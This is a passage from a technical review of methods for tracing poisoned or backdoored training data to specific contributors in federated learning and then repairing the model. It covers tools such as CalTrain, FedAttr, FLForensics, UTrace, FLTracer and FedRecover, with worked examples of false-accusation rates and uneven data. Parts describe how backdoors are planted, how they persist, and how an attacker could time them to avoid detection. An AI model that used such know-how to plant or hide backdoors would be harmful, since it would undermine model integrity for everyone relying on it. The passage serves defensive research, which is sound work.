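When a user reports a wrong output, CalTrain computes the input's fingerprint and finds the closest stored fingerprints with the label the model gave. The investigator asks the contributors for the training examples behind those fingerprints and checks them against the hashes. As with Arc, a contributor can't pass off clean data as the original, but may have deleted the original or refuse to hand it over.

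The record is fairly small. Fingerprints for the face-recognition model in the tests have 2,622 numbers each, which comes to about 10 gigabytes per million examples at four bytes per number. The size doesn't depend on the number of training rounds.

Gu and colleagues tested the lookup on a model that an attacker had trained to identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley if the photograph had a certain stamp in the corner. The nine nearest examples to a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott were all poisoned. When the stamped photograph showed Buckley, all nine were ordinary training photographs of him, which is reasonable because the model's answer was correct.

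The result for the actress Eleanor Tomlinson was less clear. Her nearest examples included poisoned images and three photographs of other women that the original dataset had mislabelled as Buckley. Gu and colleagues checked the 1,000 images listed under Buckley's name and found that 24.3% were plainly of someone else and another 26% were no longer available. They attribute the error to the poison and the mislabelling together.

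A search could therefore return examples from an honest contributor with careless labels alongside the attacker's. Similar fingerprints show that the model processes two images alike, not that one caused the error on the other. CalTrain also leaves the investigator to work out from the examples which parties are responsible, and the paper gives no true or false positive rates for identifying malicious contributors.

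The approach depends on the hardware staying secure. CalTrain's protected memory was only 128 megabytes, so most of the network had to train outside it. Citadel++, a later system described in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), protects whole virtual machines instead and prevents contributors from altering a dataset after they upload it.

### Marks that survive training

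A data provider can also prepare for a later investigation by marking its data. One kind of text watermark uses a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", and a language model then rewrites the documents with a preference for green words. A model trained on these documents picks up some of that preference. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 400 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 126 would be three standard deviations above that, or a z-score of 3.

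*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) tested whether such marks survive averaging. In the simulations, two of 30 clients trained on marked text. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the probability of an equally strong signal arising by chance was as low as $10^{-24}$. A different type of watermark left no detectable trace.

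The surviving mark disappeared when the server discarded unusual updates before averaging, and this filtering barely affected the model's quality. A stronger mark was easier to detect under plain averaging, but it also made the marked clients' updates easier to filter out. A server that filters updates to stop poisoning could therefore erase a watermark by accident, so failing to find one in the final model does not prove anyone innocent.

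Even when the mark survives, it shows only that some client used the marked text. *FedAttr* (May 2026) tries to identify that client under secure aggregation.

### Estimating one client's update from group sums

If a server learns the sum of the updates from A, B and C, and then the sum from B and C, it can subtract to get A's exact update. FedAttr makes this calculation inexact to protect A's privacy. The server averages several sums that include A, averages several that exclude A, and subtracts. It picks the other members at random, so their updates cancel only on average.

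Suppose the updates are 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D. Two groups that include A, ABC and ABD, have sums of 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.85. Two groups without A, CD and BC, have sums of 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.4. The difference, 0.45, is the estimate for A, close to the true 0.5. If the other clients' updates would cancel too well, the server draws new groups. The estimate is unreliable when there are too few groups. In one test, FedAttr wrongly flagged 29% of honest clients when it used two groups with each client and two without, but none when it used three or more of each.

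The paper's privacy protection limits how much a single estimate reveals, but the server sees all the sums behind every estimate. In the default test, the server collects 100 sums per round from ten clients. Ten suitable sums are enough to solve for the ten clients' updates, so a curious server could almost certainly recover every update exactly.

### Honest clients that inherit the mark

More generally, *FedAttr* shows that finding a watermark in a client's model doesn't prove that the client trained on marked text, even when the tester sees every update in full. In experiments with ten clients, three of which had trained on marked text, the tester added each client's update to the current global model and checked the result for the watermark. This direct test wrongly flagged between 57% and 71% of the honest clients, because the global model had already absorbed the mark in earlier rounds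 and their models carried it too.

FedAttr corrects for this by subtracting the global model's own score:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(w_t + \hat g_t^{(i)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}(w_t)$$

where $\hat g_t^{(i)}$ is the estimate of client $i$'s update. Suppose the global model scores 6.0 and the threshold is 4.

| Client | Score with its update | Change from the global model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6.3 | 0.3 |
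| Trained on marked text | 9.5 | 3.5 |

The direct test flags both clients, but only one has added much to the mark.

FedAttr then adds up the changes over $T$ rounds and divides by $\sqrt{T}$, which keeps random noise at about the same level while a steady signal grows. If the changes in the table repeat for five rounds, the honest client ends up at 0.7 and the other at 7.8. In experiments with two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates, FedAttr identified every client with marked text and flagged no honest ones. It also made no errors in a test with 100 clients.

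Honest clients could cross the fixed threshold in longer training, because a small steady bias also accumulates. Their average changes stayed within 1.2 of zero in the main experiment, but a client that scored 1.2 every round would cross the threshold in round 12.

### Could a backdoor contaminate honest clients in the same way?

FedAttr assumes that all clients follow the protocol, including those that broke the licence. A poisoner might forge its updates to hide what it did. The investigator also has less information, since the attacker chose the trigger and nobody holds a detection key.

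However, an honest client's model can also contain a backdoor. *CRFL* (2021), which studies defences against backdoors, points out that an attack in a single round infects the global model, which stays infected in later rounds even if the attackers go back to clean data. Suppose the infected model gives the wrong label a probability of 90%. After a little more training, an honest client's model gives it 88%, while an attacker's gives it 97%. Testing each model for the backdoor would implicate both clients, but the changes of −2 and +7 percentage points would distinguish the attacker from the honest client.

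FLForensics works with changes to the model, since it multiplies the gradient by each client's update. *CrowdGuard* (2022), a backdoor detector, also starts from the layer-by-layer differences between each client's model and the global model. TraceFL and ProToken use each client's complete weights, which are the weights received from the server plus the client's own update. In ProToken, the received weights add the same amount to every client's total, so they don't change the ranking.

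TraceFL is more exposed because it multiplies each client's total by its share of the data. Suppose the weights each client received contribute 10 towards the wrong answer. Hospital A, which is honest, has 60% of the data and its update adds nothing, so it scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hospital B, the attacker, has 40% and its update adds 3, so it scores 0.4 × 13 = 5.2. TraceFL would therefore name A. A simple correction is to count only the updates, which gives 0 for A and 1.2 for B. TraceFL did well in tests where clients had different amounts of data, so this error may not happen often.

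Subtracting the global model can't restore evidence that has faded. In an experiment with one malicious client among ten, *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) found that the largest deviation in the clients' final-layer values shrank as the joint model incorporated their updates. An attacker whose backdoor already works has little left to change, so its later updates may look much like those of other clients.

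However, backdoors tend to fade when the attacker stops taking part. *Neurotoxin* (2022) explains that honest updates may overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor, so an attacker usually has to keep renewing it, and each renewal is another chance to catch the attacker. An attacker who strikes once, shortly before training ends, is harder to catch because honest clients have little time to overwrite the backdoor and the attack may fall between checkpoints.

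## Accuracy when there are only a few contributors

A hospital consortium might have five members, while most of FLForensics's results come from 100 simulated clients. The server can compute influence scores for five hospitals as easily as for 100, but deciding whether the highest score justifies an accusation is harder. Most methods decide by comparing parties with one another, and with only five parties there are few comparisons to make.

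### FLForensics needs groups of clients

FLForensics clusters clients by their influence and control scores before labeling any as malicious, and Jia and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at seven clients. This was too large for ImageNet-Fruits, which they divided among only 40 clients. The eight attackers could still form a cluster, but the honest clients with many target-label examples could not, because the simulation puts only about four clients in each label group. The researchers therefore entered every client's scores twice, which gave the algorithm 80 points. The copies add no information, but they lower the effective minimum to roughly four clients.

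With five hospitals, no cluster can form, and all five count as outliers. The threshold is the suspect clusters' total control score divided by their total influence score, so without clusters it is 0/0. Depending on the code, the program either stops with an error or sets the threshold to "not a number" (NaN). In the second case, no ratio counts as less than or equal to the threshold, so the program would clear all five hospitals regardless of the evidence.

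An obvious repair is to treat each hospital as its own cluster. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Hospital | $s_i$ | $s'_i$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, malicious | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B, honest, rich in the target label | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| C, honest | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D, honest | −1 | −1 | not suspect |
| E, honest | −2 | −1 | not suspect |

The threshold is 7.2/17, or 0.42, so the method flags both A and C, although C hardly influenced the error. In a large test, C would probably share a cluster with many similar clients, whose average influence might well be negative. Requiring a minimum influence score would clear C, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

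Even among 100 clients, a lone attacker could lead FLForensics to accuse honest ones. The attacker would be an outlier, and the only suspect cluster might be the honest clients with a lot of target-label data. That cluster's ratio would equal the threshold, so FLForensics would accuse all of them along with the attacker. Jia and colleagues never tested fewer than eight attackers, on the grounds that attacks by less than 10% of clients are ineffective, but one attacker in a consortium of five is 20% of the clients.

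### What a ranking of five can show

If $n$ parties are honest and exchangeable, meaning that every order in a suspicion ranking is equally likely, each ranks first with probability $1/n$. With five honest hospitals, a given hospital therefore ranks first 20% of the time. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the party is innocent, so with five hospitals a p-value based on rank alone can't fall below 0.2. Reaching the customary 0.05 would take 20 parties.

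Even 0.2 applies only if the investigator already suspected that particular hospital. An investigator who accuses whichever hospital ranks first will make a false accusation every time there was no attack.

The same limit affects methods that rank clients accurately in tests. ProToken separated both culprits from the four honest clients in all its six-client tests. But in a single investigation of six clients, a random ranking would put two particular innocent clients in the top two places one time in 15.

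Rose and colleagues suggest that better traceback may require more misclassification events. If three events gave independent rankings of five honest hospitals, the chance that the same hospital would top all three would be $5 \times (1/5)^3$, or 4%. But the events come from the same model and data, so an honest hospital with unusual scans could top every ranking because of those scans.

An investigator could also compare each hospital's score on the suspect input with its own scores on ordinary mistakes. For example, the investigator could collect 99 mistakes with the same wrong label and check whether the hospital scores higher on the suspect input than on any of them. If the suspect input is otherwise like those mistakes, an innocent hospital would do so 1% of the time, however few members the consortium has. At UTrace's speeds on a local network, scoring 99 mistakes would take one to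 six hours.

### False accusations in a small consortium

If each of $h$ honest parties has a false positive rate of $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of accusing at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - f)^h$$

| FPR per honest party | Where the rate comes from | Four honest parties | Nine honest parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | UTrace's target | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | Unlearning against BadNets, one malicious owner | 10% | 20% |
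| 12.5% | Three rivals of FLForensics on CIFAR-10, scaling attack | 41% | 70% |

Errors are often correlated. For example, a method may flag every honest client that has many examples of the target label. At a given false-positive rate, correlated errors mean that fewer investigations produce false accusations, but those that do accuse more innocent parties. With nine honest parties and a false-positive rate of 12.5%, an investigation produces 1.1 false accusations on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false accusation is between 0.1% and 0.9%, however the errors are related.

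FLForensics accused none of the 80 honest clients in many of its tests, but its true FPR could still be as high as about 3.7% at 95% confidence. A method with that rate would make no errors among 80 independent clients 5% of the time, and it would accuse at least one innocent party in 29% of investigations with nine honest parties. The uncertainty is greater in practice because the 80 clients shared one training run and one misclassified input.

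Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent judgements of honest parties without an error. With nine honest parties per investigation, that is about 333 investigations.

### Without an honest majority

Rose and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the data owners, because UTrace looks for owners whose scores are high compared with everyone else's. It applies its threshold to standardised scores. A common way to standardise is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of owners is malicious, all with the same high score, and the honest owners all have the same low score, each malicious owner's standardised score is

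$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - p}{p}}$$

A culprit's standardised score is 3 when there is one culprit among ten owners and 1.2 when there are four, however large the gap between the original scores. If UTrace standardises scores this way, that would help explain why it often ranks accomplices above honest owners but fails to accuse them. One culprit among five gets a score of 2, the highest possible with five parties, so a threshold of 2.5 carried over from a larger consortium could never flag anyone.

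Camel's median absolute deviation has no such ceiling, but it is erratic in very small groups. Suppose three honest parties have losses of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40. The median distance from the median is 0.01, so the highest loss is nine times that distance above the median and looks like a clear outlier. If three losses are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the highest is more than three times the median distance above the median a quarter of the time.

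Some collaborations have only two members. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) mentions one between the bank WeBank and the insurer Swiss Re. With two parties, a single attacker is half of the consortium, and a difference between their scores doesn't show which score is abnormal. An honest party that is sure of its own data can infer that the other is responsible, but the scores alone wouldn't convince an outsider. Training a separate model on each party's data to see which model reproduces the fault would give more useful evidence, although both models would make more ordinary mistakes than the joint one.

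A trusted dataset can also replace the majority as the standard of comparison. The FLTrust aggregation rule has the server compute its own update from a small clean dataset and give more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. In a ten-client backdoor test in *Federated Art Chase*, the attack success rate stayed near zero until every client was malicious.

FLTrust is designed to limit damage rather than identify malicious clients, and it gave all ten clients a positive trust score in every round. But malicious clients' scores averaged 0.16 to 0.29, depending on the setting, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for honest clients, so a client's average over many rounds might help identify it. These are group averages, so individual clients' scores could still overlap. FLTrust also doesn't always stop attacks. When Jia and colleagues gave the server 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, the scaling attack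 still succeeded 64% of the time and ALIE 97%.

### UTrace with 20 owners

Rose and colleagues repeated two of UTrace's ten-owner CIFAR-10 tests with 20 owners, keeping the total amounts of data and poison the same. The table compares the TPRs for 10 and 20 owners when the same share of owners is malicious.

| Malicious owners | BadNets, 10 owners | BadNets, 20 owners | Subpopulation, 10 owners | Subpopulation, 20 owners |
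|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 95.6% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 83.5% | 63.5% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 99.0% | 70.0% | 47.1% | 79.2% |
| 40% | 95.5% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 60.2% |

More owners made the BadNets culprits harder to catch and the subpopulation culprits easier to catch. This is likely because UTrace averaged each owner's top 32 examples in both tests, even though doubling the number of owners cut each owner's share from about 5,000 examples to 2,500. The top 32 examples in a random half of a dataset should look much like the top 64 in the whole, so doubling the number of owners is similar to doubling $k$, the number of examples averaged. With ten owners, doubling $k$ also made BadNets harder to trace, while a larger $k$ made the subpopulation attack easier to trace.

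If this is right, investigators should adjust $k$ to the size of each owner's dataset. If the same data were divided among five owners instead of ten, $k = 64$ would be equivalent to $k = 32$ with ten owners. The published tests don't include five owners, so this remains a prediction.

The FPR also rose above its target in some cases. In the subpopulation attack with two of 20 owners malicious, it was 0.4% instead of 0.1%. If errors were independent, this would raise the chance of accusing at least one of the 18 honest owners from 1.8% to 7%.

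### Setting a threshold without clean data

UTrace's low FPR depends on a threshold that Rose and colleagues set using models trained on repeated random samples of clean data. A real consortium would struggle to copy this for three reasons:

- It would need data known to be clean, but its members' data are what the investigation has called into question.
- It would need many versions of itself. Researchers can divide CIFAR-10 among simulated owners as often as they like, but there is only one set of five hospitals.
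- It would need to train several extra models. By the researchers' rough comparison, a full CIFAR-10 training run in MPC takes about as long as Camel's preparation. With UTrace's gradients added, each model would take about six weeks on a local network.

Training on public data would avoid the cost of MPC, but a threshold set on public scans might not suit the hospitals' own.

The threshold would also be imprecise. If one of 1,000 independent scores exceeds it, the true rate of exceeding it could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Getting 1,000 scores from five owners would take 200 ordinary mistakes, and those scores would not be fully independent, because the owners are scored against the same mistakes and models.

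### Would an institution poison a shared model?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that poisoning poses little threat to collaborations between institutions. To forge updates, an outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there during training. Contracts bind the members, and professionals maintain their software. A plausible attack would therefore need a strong incentive, and either several members willing to collude or one willing to hack and risk prosecution. They argue that large data breaches are different because the intruders stay only briefly and steal information without changing the infrastructure. They support this part of their case with reasoning, not experiments.

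In simulations of data poisoning with 50 institutions, the attackers were individual customers or patients. Each gave their institution 100 times as much data as the average user, with false labels. This had a negligible effect on accuracy even under plain averaging, whether the attackers were spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few.

These experiments provide little evidence about a targeted attack in a consortium of five. They measured only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single attacker always got one chosen example misclassified under plain averaging. They attribute the negligible effect of untargeted attacks to the many honest institutions or users outweighing the few compromised ones. If institutions hold equal amounts of data, each has 2% of the weight among 50 but 20% among five.

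The argument about collusion also doesn't cover a dishonest member acting alone. That member already controls its own data and training software, so it needs neither an accomplice nor a break-in. A member could even mislabel its scans through carelessness, without any motive. Federated systems may check their members too little. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) notes that few studies have required the server to authenticate sites before accepting their updates.

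Huang and colleagues also consider organisations less likely to be compromised than phones and other devices, which seems reasonable. A small consortium also has fewer members that could be compromised. If each institution had an independent 1% chance of being compromised during a project, the chance of at least one compromise would be 39% among 50 institutions and 5% among five. But a compromised member would have ten times as much weight in the smaller group as in the larger one.

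There is little direct evidence from real consortia. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no traceback test with ten or fewer real institutions, but it did not cover medical journals, which may contain one. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of backdoored code-completion models, still cites the FLForensics and UTrace papers as its examples of federated traceback. Both papers use public datasets divided among simulated parties.

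## Accuracy when contributors' data differ

An honest contributor can look malicious because nobody else has data like its own. Suppose ten hospitals supply 5,000 scans each. One of them, the specialist, has 400 cases of a rare disease, while the other nine have three cases each. After training, the model wrongly names that disease for a healthy patient. The specialist is an obvious suspect because its updates are unusual, it has strongly influenced every output that names the disease, and removing it changes the model more than removing any other hospital. But another hospital may have planted a backdoor, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake.

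### Which methods would accuse the specialist

Detectors that compare clients within a round would probably flag the specialist. FLTracer guards against this in only one of its four tests, by checking whether a client's updates have changed over time. Another test looks for unusual weights in the model's last layer, where a hospital with 400 cases of a rare disease is likely to stand out. Zhang and colleagues treat a client as malicious if any one test is positive, so FLTracer could flag the specialist in every round, even if its updates are steady. Comparing the specialist with its own past in all four tests would clear it, but also any hospital that had poisoned its data before round 1.

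The specialist would also get a high influence score, because its updates push almost any scan towards the disease. FLForensics's control score should clear it if the control input is well chosen. If the healthy patient's scan resembles the disease, the specialist might score 8 on that scan and only 3 on random noise. It might score 9 on a genuine case of the disease, which would show that its influence isn't specific to the mistake.

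The result of the removal test depends on what caused the mistake. If hospital A planted a backdoor, retraining without the specialist leaves A's poison in place, so the mistake remains and the specialist is cleared. If the mistake is ordinary, retraining without the specialist leaves only 27 cases of the disease, and the model may stop predicting it. The disease's probability on the reported scan might fall from 90% to 2%, which gives the specialist a score of 3.8. The investigator should therefore run the same test on genuine cases of the disease. Removing the specialist would lower the disease's probability on those scans too, while removing a hospital that had planted a backdoor should barely change it.

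Among the lineage methods, TraceFL is likely to attribute any diagnosis of the disease to the specialist hospital, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Tracing a genuine case for comparison would reveal this. CalTrain looks for similar training examples among those with the label the model gave, 94% of which belong to the specialist. A doctor could clear the specialist by confirming that the scans CalTrain finds are correctly labelled. A planted watermark would not implicate the specialist, since having many cases of a disease does not put the mark in its updates.

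### A specialist that is guilty

Comparing the mistake with a genuine case can also protect a guilty specialist. Suppose the specialist plants a backdoor whose target label is its own rare disease. Its poisoned data give it an influence score of 16 on the reported scan, and its honest cases give it a control score of 8. The ratio of the control score to the reported scan's score is 0.5. If no other hospital is suspect, the test that FLForensics uses to screen out ordinary errors would end the investigation, because it treats any ratio between 0.2 and 5 as innocent. The removal test has the same weakness, since retraining without the specialist would affect predictions on both the reported scan and the genuine cases.

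A better test would replace the specialist's data with cases of the disease from outside the consortium and train again. If the new model recognises the disease but no longer makes the mistake, something in the specialist's own data was responsible. If the mistake remains, the specialist's data were not needed to produce it. Finding several hundred outside cases of a rare disease would be difficult.

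### Giving each client a favoured label

Researchers usually simulate uneven data by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly. Jia and colleagues randomly sort clients into $C$ groups, one for each label. An example with label $y$ goes to group $y$ with probability $\rho$ and to each other group with probability $(1-\rho)/(C-1)$. Within a group, every client is equally likely to receive it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten labels, so each of 100 clients gets about 500 images:

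| $\rho$ | Images of the favoured label | Images of each other label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 39 |
| 0.5 (default) | 250 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 350 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 0 |

FLForensics made no errors when $\rho$ was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.7, it missed three of the 20 malicious clients (15%) but still flagged no honest ones. Jia and colleagues report no results above 0.7.

The three attackers that FLForensics missed may have held many images of the target label themselves. If attackers were spread evenly over the groups, about two of the 20 would belong to the group that favours that label. At $\rho = 0.7$, each of those two would hold about 350 images of the target label, which would raise its control score. This is a guess, because the paper does not report which attackers FLForensics missed.

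The simulation also has about ten clients sharing each favoured label, so no client is the only one that favours its label. Honest clients with many examples of the target label can therefore form their own cluster, which FLForensics can compare with the attackers' cluster. A single hospital with unusual data would be an outlier, and these tests provide little evidence of how often FLForensics would flag it as malicious.

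FLForensics accused some label-rich honest clients when the server used the FLAME aggregation rule. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the scaling attack being less effective under FLAME, but their results give this explanation little support. The attack succeeded about as often under FLAME (64.4%) as under FLTrust (64.2%), where FLForensics accused none of these clients, so something else about FLAME may have changed the scores.

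### Drawing label shares at random

The other common simulation uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. Its parameter, usually written $\alpha$, controls how even the shares are. A small value gives most of a client's data to a few labels, and a large value makes the shares nearly equal. These are typical holdings for a client with 500 images and ten labels:

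| Parameter for each label | Most common label | Second | Fifth | Least common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 110 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 25 |

Some programs instead use the distribution to divide each label's examples among the clients. This gives clients a similar mix of labels but also makes some datasets larger than others.

Papers do not always define $\alpha$ in the same way. Rose and colleagues set it to 100 in all their UTrace experiments, but they multiply it by each label's share of the whole dataset. With ten equally common labels, this gives a parameter of 10 per label, which corresponds to the last row of the table. They fairly describe the resulting distribution as almost uniform. Their additional tests, with 20 owners and with text and malware data, use the same setting.

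This setting hides the effect of UTrace's lack of a control score. In the CIFAR-10 tests with ten owners, each owner has about 5,000 images, including roughly 250 with its rarest label. UTrace averages 32 examples per owner, so every owner has enough images with the label the model wrongly gave to fill all 32.

In the hospital example, only the specialist could do that. Suppose scans of the disease have an average similarity of 0.4 to the misclassified scan, and the most similar other scans average 0.05. The specialist scores 0.4, while each of the others scores

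$$\frac{3 \times 0.4 + 29 \times 0.05}{32} \approx 0.08$$

The specialist would stand out by a wide margin even if nobody had attacked. A threshold set on models trained with near-uniform data would not allow for this, so UTrace's low false positive rate may not carry over to hospitals with different specialities. A natural remedy would be to score every owner on a genuine case as well, as FLForensics does with its control input, but Rose and colleagues do not test such a remedy.

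### Detectors that claim to handle uneven data

Zhang and colleagues tested FLTracer and two other methods on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, varying how unevenly the data was split among clients. The other methods were DnC, which looks for outlying updates, and MKrum, which discards the updates furthest from the rest. The first row shows the most extreme split, where each client has images of only one label.

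| Clients' data | FLTracer TPR | FLTracer FPR | DnC FPR | MKrum FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per client | 94% | 7.7% | 27.8% | 24.8% |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 100% | 0.2% or 2.3% | 2.3% or 0.2% | 23.2% |
| Dirichlet, 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.3% |
| IID | 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The second row is uncertain because the FPRs of FLTracer and DnC are swapped between two of the paper's tables. FLTracer clearly did better than DnC in the extreme case, but an FPR of 7.7% among nine honest clients still means about seven false flags in every ten rounds.

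MKrum's errors have little to do with uneven data. Its figures fit a rule that discards three of the ten clients in every round, although only one of the ten is malicious. Such a rule discards at least two of the nine honest clients each time, so the FPR can't fall below 22% even if all clients have identical data. FLAME's FPR was also high on IID data, at 27%. A detector can therefore beat MKrum and FLAME on uneven data without being especially good at recognising unusual honest clients. A fairer test would compare each detector's results on even and uneven data.

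Abacha and colleagues provide part of that comparison in their tests of FedSurrogate. The table shows the average success rate of three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 under different defences.

| Defence | IID data | Dirichlet, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| FLAME | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| FoolsGold | 0.5% | 25.9% |
| AlignIns | 0.3% | 60.7% |

AlignIns, which checks the direction of clients' updates, went from the best of these defences to the worst. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, it stopped nearly all attacks with either kind of data. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates pointed in more varied directions on CIFAR-100, which made the tightly grouped malicious updates easier to isolate. If so, uneven data can sometimes help a detector. However, these results measure only how often attacks succeeded, and the IID results do not include how many honest clients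 each defence rejected.

According to *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, uneven data can distort comparisons within a single round, which is partly why FedMAST also uses a history of accepted updates. FedMAST still repeatedly rejected the same few honest clients. An average false positive rate would hide this, so tests on uneven data should also report the rate for the worst-affected client.

### Data divided by real users

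Some datasets record who produced each example, so researchers can make each person a client. Zhang and colleagues did this with HAR, which contains smartphone movement data from 30 people, labelled with six activities. Across four backdoor attacks, FLTracer's TPR was at least 98.5% and its FPR was between 2.1% and 4.6%. Its FPR was between 0.1% and 6.8% in the main backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, where the data were divided using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, so the real division was no harder for FLTracer than the simulated one. DnC did worse on HAR, where it wrongly flagged 30% to 35% of honest clients, compared with at most 28% in the same CIFAR-10 tests. The datasets and models also differ, so the way the data were divided may not explain these results.

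Jia and colleagues' Sentiment140 test uses tweets from 927 real people but merges them at random into 100 clients of about nine people each, which averages out much of the difference between individuals. If the share of negative tweets varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard deviation between random groups of nine would be only about 7 points. FLForensics's FPR of up to 3.8% on this dataset therefore comes from fairly mild differences between clients' data.

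Zhang and colleagues also tested FLTracer on data that change over time, using road photographs from the BDD100K driving dataset. Clients began with daytime images, then added dusk images after round 200 and night-time images after round 300. FLTracer blocked a backdoor attack that began at round 200. But every client's data changed in the same way at the same time. A change at only one client, such as a hospital replacing its scanner, would be harder for FLTracer to handle.

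### Differences that label simulations leave out

Hospitals differ in how often they see each disease, and also in the kind of images they collect, the reliability of their labels and the size of their datasets. Dividing CIFAR-10 by label gives clients different mixes of classes, but the same kind of photographs and equally reliable labels. The $\rho$ method also gives them datasets of about the same size.

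**Different inputs.** Suppose the specialist examines suspected cases with a special scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The model may learn to associate the mark with the disease, which is effectively an accidental backdoor, and then misdiagnose a healthy patient examined on the same machine. The specialist would have a high influence score on that patient's marked scan and could have a low one on an unmarked control scan. FLForensics uses this pattern to identify attackers. A control scan of a genuine case with the same mark might clear the specialist, but the investigator would have to notice the mark to choose such a scan.

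**Dataset size.** Abacha and colleagues chose a similarity measure that ignores the length of updates, because length varies with how much data a client has. FLForensics also removes the effect of length, by rescaling the updates. Neither method removes the extra randomness in a small client's updates. If a client computes one gradient from all its data, sampling noise is ten times as large with 50 examples as with 5,000.

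A contributor can also look suspicious just because it has more data. Suppose honest examples' similarities to the misclassified input follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A contributor's 32 most similar examples would average about 0.20 if it had 500 examples and about 0.35 if it had 50,000. UTrace would therefore rank the larger contributor as more suspicious, even though both drew their data from the same source. Averaging the same percentage of each contributor's examples would largely remove this bias but make a small amount of poison in a large dataset harder to find.

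**Label quality.** An honest hospital might mislabel 50 similar-looking cases of a common condition as the rare disease. The subpopulation attack in UTrace's tests does much the same thing on purpose. The two could produce identical training data, and therefore identical gradients, influence scores and effects when removed. Tracing the fault to the careless hospital would correctly identify its source, but the investigator would need evidence from outside the model, such as the hospital's records of who labelled the scans and when, to establish whether anyone acted deliberately.

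## Repairing the model after a contributor is removed

Suppose an investigator has correctly identified hospital A as the source of a backdoor. Excluding A from future rounds doesn't repair the model, because A's past updates are already part of the parameters. Further training with honest clients may gradually remove the backdoor, but nobody can predict how long that would take.

Subtracting A's stored updates from the finished model doesn't work either. Once A had shifted the model, the other hospitals computed their updates from the shifted version, so those updates partly compensate for A's influence. When A's updates are removed, that compensation becomes an error. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested nearly the same shortcut by going back to the initial model and replaying only the honest clients' stored updates. The resulting models did little better than random guessing.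 *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the models misclassified 85% to 90% of test images, compared with 5% to 7% after full retraining.

### Full retraining

The standard repair is to remove the identified clients and retrain from the initial model, so that nothing those clients sent can affect the result. Restarting from a later saved model would be quicker, but the server usually doesn't know when the attack began, and if a client was malicious from round 1, only the initial model is clean.

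Training takes 2,000 rounds in Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, so a full retraining with 80 of the 100 clients remaining requires 160,000 new updates, a heavy burden if the clients are phones. In MPC, a single retraining can take months. However, an investigator who found the culprit by leave-one-party-out retraining already has the repaired model, the one trained without the culprit.

Retraining also requires the honest clients to still be available. Suppose five hospitals trained the original model. If the server removes hospital A, and hospital B, which was honest, has since left the consortium, the new model learns from only three hospitals. Retraining in MPC also loses honest data if an owner has lawfully deleted its records. Departures matter less when the clients are phones, because the server can recruit others.

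### FedRecover

FedRecover replays the training without the removed clients, but the server estimates most of the updates itself. It needs the global model and every client's update from every original round, and it works as follows:

1. The server returns to the initial model and keeps only the remaining clients.
2. In the first 20 rounds, those clients compute exact updates on their own data, as in ordinary training.
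3. After that, the server estimates each client's update from the one it stored in the same round of the original training.
4. Every tenth round, the server asks all the remaining clients for exact updates.
5. If any entry of an estimate is unusually large, the server asks that client for an exact update. It sets the limit so that at most one in a million entries of the stored updates exceeded it in any original round.
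6. The last five rounds use exact updates again.

The estimate is

$$\hat g_t^{(i)} = \bar g_t^{(i)} + \tilde H_t^{(i)}\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_t^{(i)}$ are the stored model and update, $\hat w_t$ is the model in the replay, and $\tilde H_t^{(i)}$ is the estimated curvature. Updates here are gradients, which the server subtracts. FLDetector uses the same relationship to compare consecutive rounds, whereas FedRecover compares the same round in two training runs.

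In a model with one parameter, $w$, suppose hospital B's gradient is $2(w - 3)$, so $w = 3$ fits B's data best. In some round of the original training, $w$ was 5.0 in the poisoned model and B sent a gradient of 4.0. In the replay without A, $w$ is 2.0. If the server reused the stored gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ would move to 1.6, away from 3. The corrected gradient estimate is 4.0 + 2 × (2.0 − 5.0) = −2.0, which moves $w$ to 2.2, towards 3.

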